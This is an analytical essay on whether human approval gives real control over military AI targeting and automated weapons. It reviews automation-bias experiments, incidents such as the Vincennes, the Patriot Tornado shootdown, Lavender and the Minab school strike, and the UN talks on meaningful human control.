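Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked more directly at mistakes. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The key comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all they needed, and only when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and other factors, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

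The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, look lower because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The adjusted figures also cannot be compared with the 58% and 67% from the robot experiments, which are shares of disagreements only.

The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the comparison does not prove it. They volunteered for the study, and they answered three years after the civilians. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

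Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, at a rate of about 45% in both groups. This figure is probably far too high. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so if people failed to switch to it in 45% of all rounds, they kept their first answer in about nine out of ten cases of good advice. In most of those cases, their first answer was probably already right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

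Research on automation bias, much of it originally about pilots, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The aircraft experiments test only errors of commission, so they are more informative about a person in the loop than about a person on the loop, who has to notice mistakes without prompting.

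### Military participants who distrust the machine

The largest experiments with serving personnel found no sign that they defer to machines. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI system that proposes targets. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

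*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

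The sample and the replica make this the best available evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. The result is hard to reconcile with reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats these reports, but Kahn and colleagues think they are probably mistaken.

However, the experiments compared a machine with human analysts, so they show only that participants trusted the machine less than the analysts. People who approve a colleague's targets too readily could approve a computer's slightly less readily and still miss most of the errors in both.

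General distrust of the machine also does little to improve accuracy. If suspicion raises the rejection rates for both correct and wrong targets in the earlier example from 5% to 30%, the reviewer approves 70 wrong targets instead of 95, but wrong targets still make up 10% of those approved. Fewer people are wrongly attacked because the reviewer rejects more targets of both kinds.

Australian officer cadets took little notice of AI labels in a simpler task. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 cadets to play a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which somebody produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a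 wrong one and some none. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the other 27 saw darker, blurred footage.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. In the clear clips of a person with a rifle or a camera, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. In the blurred clips they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2%, presumably by chance. With so few people in the blurred round, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The labels were also wrong about half the time, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake.

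The cadets made many mistakes of their own. In the clear clips with wrong labels, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held a camera. The cadets usually shot the person with the camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. A reviewer's independence from the machine is therefore useful only if the reviewer can reliably identify what they see.

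Two other studies of moral choices suggest different things about deference. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), a study from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, participants decided some cases without AI, some with an aggressive AI and some with a cautious one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible when working with either AI. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on a military dilemma, often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. Both findings could be true, since people may be swayed by advice they believe they have discounted.

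### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what participants could see. People deferred to the machine most often in the robot experiments, where the evidence disappeared before the advice arrived. They followed wrong advice less often when an aircraft's features were in plain view. The Australian cadets, who watched the person reach for the object, mostly relied on what they saw. When the footage was blurred, fewer of those cadets said the labels had made no difference.

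The Israeli experiments fit this pattern less well, because more information made participants more willing to accept the machine's targets. But those participants distrusted the machine at first. Better information may lead people to rely less on a machine they trust too much and more on one they trust too little.

The machine's error rate probably matters too. In the aircraft, robot and Australian experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time, or more when it disagreed with a capable participant. An army is unlikely to buy a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Someone who has approved several hundred good targets in a row may stop looking for a bad one. Chatbot users seem to become less careful too.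 Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found people spending less and less time checking a language model's answers.

Better machines could therefore make approval matter less. Suppose the share of wrong proposals falls from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer relaxes and rejects only 20% of the wrong ones instead of 80%. If the reviewer still rejects 5% of the right targets, 1.7% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 2.3% before. The attacks are slightly more accurate, but the reviewer now reduces the share of wrong targets only from 2% to 1.7%, compared with a reduction from 10% to 2.3% before.

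### Tests of remedies

A common proposal is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The robot and aircraft experiments did this, and participants in the robot experiments still changed most of the answers that the robot disputed. A first answer is evidently not enough when people have little confidence in it. It may still help somewhat, but we can't tell how much from these experiments because no group saw the advice first.

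The proposal is also harder to apply to targeting than to a quiz. If software selects a truck for review, the reviewer knows it was selected before forming an opinion. An army could hide the software's selections by mixing in other vehicles, though that would take time.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger "cognitive forcing", such as requiring people to deliberate for a period before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They did not test these methods on decisions to kill, but they point out that Buçinca and colleagues used such methods to reduce overtrust when people were planning healthy meals.

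There is little evidence on the effect of longer review. In the aircraft experiments, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both more time pressure and a more obscured aircraft, so either could be the cause. The Australian researchers suspect that their cadets relied less on the labels because the clips gave them ample time, and some cadets complained that the clips felt too long. The robot experiments show that time alone is not enough, because participants had as long as they wanted but nothing they could use to check whether the robot was right.

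Another remedy is to explain the machine's proposals. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced participants' aversion to the system and, according to *Black Box Warfare*, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This is an improvement if the system is good and people were rejecting it out of prejudice. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that the most effective designs push people to verify a machine's output independently. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to show the same explanations alongside known errors and count how many errors people rejected.

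Telling people how reliable the machine is also has mixed effects. In the aircraft experiments, researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the researchers had randomised accuracy separately from the description, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets responded sensibly to an uninformative description, and soldiers could do the same with a certificate based on unrealistic tests.

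A general description of this kind also gives no information about the particular target on the screen. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose showing the AI's confidence in each label in future experiments, but their own labels did not include it.

### What surveys ask about control

Surveys can show what people want or say they trust, but not whether human approval of machine recommendations works. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers rated their trust in AI in imaginary scenarios from a large war. The scenarios varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died.

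On a scale from zero to one, the officers' average trust was 0.70 when the AI had the highest precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when it was under international regulation and when it was not fully autonomous.

It is hard to know what the officers meant by this last preference. Lushenko describes the less autonomous option as one that "retains a degree of human control" and treats the absence of full autonomy as the presence of human oversight. This builds the necessity claim into the comparison, because it classes any weapon that works without human involvement as one without human control. Some officers may have wanted a person to take part in each attack, while others may only have wanted assurance that the AI would do what its users intended. An officer who would trust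 an unsupervised gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but not an unsupervised drone over a city, could not express that difference by rating full autonomy.

Research on public opinion is similarly ambiguous. Lushenko summarises work by Kreps and colleagues as showing that people support military AI more when it is more accurate and when there is less "machine control", another phrase that could refer either to who takes part or to what the weapon does. Other studies suggest that the public cares a great deal about what the weapons do. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons depended mostly on how prone the weapons were to error, and that misidentified targets reduced it most. According to Horowitz, support also rises when the weapons protect soldiers.

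Surveys could separate human involvement from human control by varying a weapon's limits on area, duration and targets independently of whether a person watches it. They could also ask why people want a person involved. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied the level of autonomy in three experiments on the American public. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Measuring these separately is useful because someone might want an operator in the loop mainly to have a person to blame.

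People's stated attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to how they will treat its advice. West Point cadets and the comparable civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In a statistical comparison of the two groups, a person's attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. A survey showing that officers are sceptical of AI therefore does not establish that they will catch its mistakes.

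### What a simulation leaves out

No lives were at stake in these experiments. The West Point cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks. The robot experiments reminded people that children could die, but the participants knew that none would. Real stakes could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's recommendation. The Israeli participants became warier of the machine as the expected collateral damage rose, which suggests that people may take more care when lives depend on them. But a frightened or exhausted operator may find it easier to accept the machine's answer.

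The experiments also involved unrealistically few decisions. In the robot, aircraft and Australian experiments, each person made ten or twelve, not counting practice. To show how AI could affect a reviewer's workload, Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. A person who examines a dozen clips carefully might not examine the fiftieth target of the day, or the five-thousandth of the campaign, as carefully.

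The experiments also mostly leave out commanders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who then approved a wrong target would be following orders, and an experiment that tested individuals for automation bias would miss the problem.

Perhaps the biggest difference from war is that experimenters usually know the right answer, because they created the targets. In war, investigators may never establish whether the person in a destroyed building was a fighter, so an army may not know how many of its machine's proposals are wrong, or how many of the wrong ones its reviewers reject. It could at least test its reviewers in exercises by slipping known civilians and military targets into their queue and counting how many of each they reject. The results would still come from peacetime, but they would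 apply to the army's own staff, using its own system at the speed it expects of them.

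## What incidents and wartime use show

When a real attack goes wrong, investigators have to work out what the machine displayed, how people interpreted it, and whether they had time to act. Official inquiries examined much of this in the older cases, which involve air defence. For Gaza and Iran, the public record consists mostly of anonymous testimony.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many objects at once by radar and shows their positions to the crew on screens. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that, and the captain had to turn a key to fire.

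The crew had accurate data. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But an operator briefly picked up a military code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule but found no match, partly because the control room was dark and the airliner was late.

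A crew member then began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although their own screen should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the report on instead. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," he told investigators, "because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

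Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he had less than a minute for the decision itself, while also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited until it was about nine miles away and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

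Two senior officers who reviewed Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry backed the captain but disagreed about what had misled him. General George Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and that the crew member, already sure of an attack, may have ignored data that did not fit. Admiral William Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive, given how little time was left. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, suggest that the display contributed to the mistake. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to an American plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found an aircraft that was descending. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, which the American investigators rejected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to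 U.S. Errors*.

People made every important decision and still destroyed an aircraft they would not have chosen to destroy if they had identified it correctly, so this is a case of involvement without control. The machine's data were right and the officers would have done better to believe them, which means the case does not fit the usual warning about trusting machines too much. It also does not support letting Aegis fire by itself, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

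USS Sides, a frigate some 18 miles away, had the same radar data through a link between the ships' computers. Bode and Watts report that its captain did not fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. This suggests that a person with those data could have judged the aircraft correctly, although the Sides was not in the gun battle. But holding fire was also risky. In May 1987 the captain of USS Stark had chosen not to fire on an Iraqi jet that the ship had observed for an hour, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 of the crew. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first.

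### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was meant to shoot down ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its computer classified objects partly by their flight paths and partly by whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" query.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. They had little other information, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two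 friend-or-foe signals in use. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado that was returning to base.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also reports that a Patriot system targeted an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

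The American and British investigators of the Tornado's loss emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British board also thought the transponder had failed, but it listed other contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. The army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

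The Patriot crew could have prevented the deaths aboard the Tornado by waiting a little longer, but they had no way of knowing that, and their training discouraged waiting. They approved the computer's mistake based on information that came almost entirely from the computer. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense). The Tornado shootdown is the incident with a published inquiry that comes closest to Article 36's example of an operator who presses a button when a light comes on.

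The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gave a statistical reason why such a mistake was likely. Over 30 days, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. They shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Even at that low rate, 18% of their engagements were against their own side, if they engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The board described the system's operation as "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit skies with so many friendly aircraft. The automation also worked as intended against missiles. The Patriots engaged all nine, at least eight successfully, and none did any damage.

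The board recommended "more operator involvement and control", better identification equipment and better links between air defence units. It conceded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot and Vincennes accidents to earlier decisions by procurement officials and by contractors who developed the software without enough contact with its users.

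Most of the factors on the British list were also in place before the Tornado appeared on the radar: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes and the aircraft's route. People had set limits on what a Patriot could treat as a missile, but those limits were too loose for that war. The incident therefore weakens the case for limits set in advance as well as the case for approval.

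### Air defence operators

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and looked closely at failures of four, including the Patriot and Aegis. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that armed forces now accept this as normal without ever having decided that it should be. Diplomats negotiating a standard of human control could find that armed forces have already set a lower one in practice.

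Bode and Watts say operators need three things to exercise meaningful control: they must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. Their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms, they could not see the wider airspace, and they had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust.

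In 2014, a Russian-made Buk launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher seems to have operated without its usual radar and command vehicles, and its operators probably had no link to civilian air traffic data. Bode and Watts admit that nobody knows how much of the engagement was automatic, so the case is better evidence about missing information than about automation.

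Their conclusion that the interaction between operator and machine is "the decisive element" in control goes further than their evidence. They chose the four systems because those systems had shot down the wrong aircraft. That is a reasonable way to study how operators fail, but it can't show how often they fail. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might also have saved the Tornado, even if the crew that shot it down had known and done the same things.

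### Lavender in Gaza

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the existence of a decision-support system of the same name. It reported that the Israeli army used the system to identify suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The article's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*.

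The officers said that early in the war they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone. In the extract reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one describes giving each target about "20 seconds" before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10%, along with the army's reply that the computer's data are only advisory and that people still make the key decisions.

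No independent investigator has established who is right. The Israeli experiments in which soldiers distrusted a targeting machine give some reason to doubt the officers' account. But the first-hand testimony of six people is also evidence, and the soldiers in the experiments were not working through a list of thousands.

If the figures are roughly right, the check could hardly have worked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only if the person wrongly marked is a woman. If, hypothetically, 5% of those 3,700 people were women, the check would remove 185 names and lower the share of wrong targets on the list from 10% to about 9.5%.

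The army replied to a complaint about control with a statement about involvement, and the two may both be true. A person who spends 20 seconds on a target and then authorises a bombing has made the decision, in the sense that the bombing would not have happened without that authorisation.

By the officers' account, the person approving a target from Lavender was involved but lacked control. Whether the army as a whole lacked control is less clear. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the system was doing much of what they intended, and the complaint would be that they intended something the law forbids. Having officers review targets more carefully would not fix that unless commanders also let them refuse approval.

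### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, also supports decisions without firing anything. During the 2026 war on Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target, and with what munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

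On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school stood on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The American targeting data had not caught up. Accounts differ on what the people who reviewed the target could have known:

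- Semafor notes that public information and recent satellite images showed a school with its own entrance, but that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.
- CNN's sources, whom the New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites, say that alerts inside the Pentagon's own targeting platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".
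- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note identifying the school, which the military missed, and targeting databases that were not connected to each other.

Nobody has published how long anyone spent on this target.

The military began investigating within days of the school strike in Iran. Findings went to US Central Command in April, but an official told reporters that the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to KEYT. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It still had not done so by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

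In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. A newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstated this, because the officials named AI as one cause among several. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November, the company was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

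Officials have repeatedly pointed to the person who approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper said his forces used advanced AI tools but humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Other officials called it "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target, Futurism reports. If a person did approve the strike, that establishes human involvement, but whether that person also made an error depends on which account is right. If reviewers saw only the old data, they could not have known that the building was a school, and they had no more control than the Tornado's attackers. If they saw alerts and dismissed them, they had the means to control the strike and did not use them. The two accounts could also describe different people, with a senior official deciding to skip the checks and a lower-level reviewer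 approving what was left.

Minab is therefore probably a case of involvement without control, but it is weak evidence about what AI contributed. A planner with a paper map and a ten-year-old target list could have made the same mistake. The database had the building's location right but its use wrong, so the error did not come from Maven's poor record at recognising objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. If AI mattered, it was probably because fast planning left nobody with the job of comparing old and new pictures. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that duty is the same whatever software the planners use.

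### Weapons that need little or no live involvement

In all these cases, a person took part in the attack and it went wrong. Evidence that people can control a weapon without taking part would have to come from weapons that nobody operates during the engagement. The most common of these defend ships and bases at close range.

Phalanx, a gun in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles "without immediate human supervision" once someone has switched it to automatic mode, Watts told the British parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Manufacturers had sold about 850 of them by the time Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue. Many comparable systems respond about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time and conclude that human control over such systems has become almost meaningless.

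On another reading of the six seconds, close-in guns are the best real example of human control with hardly any live involvement. As with C-RAM, whatever control people have over the gun probably comes from earlier decisions about when to switch it to automatic, where to point it, and what speed and direction of approach count as a threat. Davidovic, writing in War on the Rocks, used ship defences as an example of systems that can work less well with a person in the loop.

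The guns are not a pure example of relying on limits set in advance, because militaries normally keep someone watching who can switch them off, even if that person could not stop a particular burst. It is also unclear how often crews use automatic mode. Bode and Watts point out that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a system may have automatic functions its owners rarely use. Governments and manufacturers have little reason to publish failed tests. The use of these guns shows that navies are willing to rely on preset limits against missiles at sea, but not how well those limits would work over a crowded coast.

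Anti-radar loitering munitions such as the Harpy circle over an area, wait for a radar to transmit, and dive into the radar without needing an operator to approve the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists them among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. Their target profile is narrow because few civilians run air defence radars.

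A radar's transmission does not show who owns the radar, however, or who is standing next to it. Even the human pilot of the F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery in 2003 mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one. A munition that detected only that a radar was transmitting could make the same mistake, unless its users kept it away from their own batteries or it could distinguish between types of radar. Inquiries into the Vincennes and Tornado incidents were published, but there is no published inquiry into a Harpy strike. These weapons could be under control without anyone's involvement. The public evidence shows that they exist and can operate without it, but not that they have hit only what their users intended.

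Some drones in Ukraine fall between these categories. A pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. The pilot chooses the target moments before impact but can't call off the attack once the link is lost. These drones are therefore like "fire and forget" missiles, and their use doesn't show whether people can control a weapon without taking part in the attack.

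Drones that find targets for themselves would be a better test, and Ukrainian developers are cautious about them. One developer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, and the companies consider the risk of collateral damage too high. That figure measures only missed targets, so it doesn't show how often these drones would attack the wrong thing, such as a tractor.

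### What the record leaves out

Attacks that go wrong are recorded far more often than attacks that someone stops. If reviewers rejected 990 of 1,000 mistaken strike proposals, the other ten would become incidents, and investigators would find that a person had approved each strike. Anyone who read only those ten reports would think that approval never works, even though it had prevented 99% of the mistakes. Incidents can disprove the claim that a person's presence guarantees control, but they can't show how often approval fails.

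The same bias affects unwatched weapons, perhaps more strongly. If one hits the wrong vehicle, there may be no witness on the attacker's side to report it. A short list of known accidents could mean that these weapons are safe, or that armed forces seldom use them where they could do much harm.

Comparison cases are also scarce. To find out what Maven changed in Iran, researchers would need a similar campaign without it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, although supporters of such systems often promise fewer civilian deaths. Harm to civilians increased after AI targeting was introduced, but an army that adopts new targeting software may also be stepping up its attacks or loosening its rules, and any of these changes could raise the toll.

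Secrecy makes the most recent cases the hardest to judge. The Pentagon classified the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and released only a summary, and it has not published even a summary for Minab. The Vincennes inquiry is so informative because Aegis recorded both its own data and the crew's actions at their consoles, which let investigators compare the crew's memories with what their screens had shown. If the Pentagon has kept similar records from the targeting platform used for Minab, they could show whether anyone saw the alerts about old intelligence before approving the strike.

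## How the talks came to centre on human control, 2013 to 2023

Governments first debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations on 30 May 2013, in the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had asked them to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics" until they agreed on rules. He told the council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*.

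*Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham 2013), published for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, contains a transcript of remarks by about two dozen states on autonomous weapons. None of them proposed "human control" as a standard. They talked mostly about whether a person would be involved. France wanted to preserve "the role of human beings in the decision to open fire". The European Union referred to weapons that select targets "without a human in-the-loop", and Britain to weapons that do so "without human agency". Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, asked how anyone could maintain accountability "when humans are no longer involved in the final decision".

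The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots referred to both human involvement and human control. Its speaker called human control over violent force essential, then asked for a ban on weapons that attack "without meaningful human intervention". Two days earlier, in the campaign's press release *UN* (2013), Peter Asaro had objected to weapons that fire "without meaningful human supervision or control". In a press release that Lawfare reprinted, Heyns contrasted autonomous robots with drones, which he said still had a "human in the loop" who decides to use lethal force.

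Some governments had already taken positions they would hold for years. Pakistan supported a ban. Britain opposed one and said existing law was sufficient. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" because Parliament had not debated the subject. The United States pointed to its own policy and said ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot systems had been able to operate autonomously under human supervision for decades.

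Several governments also said the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for the discussion. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) credits France with leading the move to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which turned a human rights issue into a security one. Kane later told the Carnegie Council that she had pressed governments to make the move, and that sixteen countries backed action under the CCW. The CCW had more military and legal expertise, but it could adopt decisions only by consensus.

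### From the machine's abilities to the person's role

States held informal expert meetings under the CCW in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the May 2014 meeting, specialists in robotics, law and philosophy doubted that fully autonomous weapons would ever have human qualities such as judgement, according to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014). Article 36 used the meetings to promote meaningful human control, and Sharkey dates governments' interest in the idea to 2014. At the end of 2016, states set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

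The Group soon got stuck on how to define an autonomous weapon. As Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* recounts, Norway described one as a system that can search for, identify and attack targets with lethal force "without human intervention". Britain's definition was much narrower, requiring a system to understand a high level of intent and choose its own course of action. The Harpy, which hunts for radars, arguably fits Norway's description, but no existing weapon fits Britain's. Russia complained about conflicting definitions. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed doing without a working definition.

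Governments could avoid this dispute by talking about human control, because they could ask what people must do without first agreeing how sophisticated a machine has to be. The American delegation made a similar argument in a 2017 passage that the United States later quoted. It wrote that measuring machine intelligence would "incorrectly focus on the machine" when the law concerns how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do.

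By April 2018 the vocabulary had changed. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the CCW Group of Governmental Experts that "virtually all states" now wanted to keep human control over the use of force, and that most of them used the term "human control", though a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment". The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that delegations generally saw human control as a core concept for narrowing their work. They also noted that technical criteria alone might not be enough to define the weapons, since autonomy is a matter of degree and can vary between a weapon's functions.

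The Group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, turned this into a practical agenda. He drew a diagram of the "touch points" between people and a weapon. By August, it ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, training and deployment, to use and a review afterwards. Delegations then discussed what people could do at each point.

The diplomats also heard about real weapons, including an anti-tank artillery shell that releases two munitions. Each munition scans an area 200 metres across for a target and destroys itself if it finds none. People choose the area but cannot call off the attack once the shell has released the munitions. The shell had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. So the diplomats knew of a weapon that governments considered lawful and that relied on limits set in advance.

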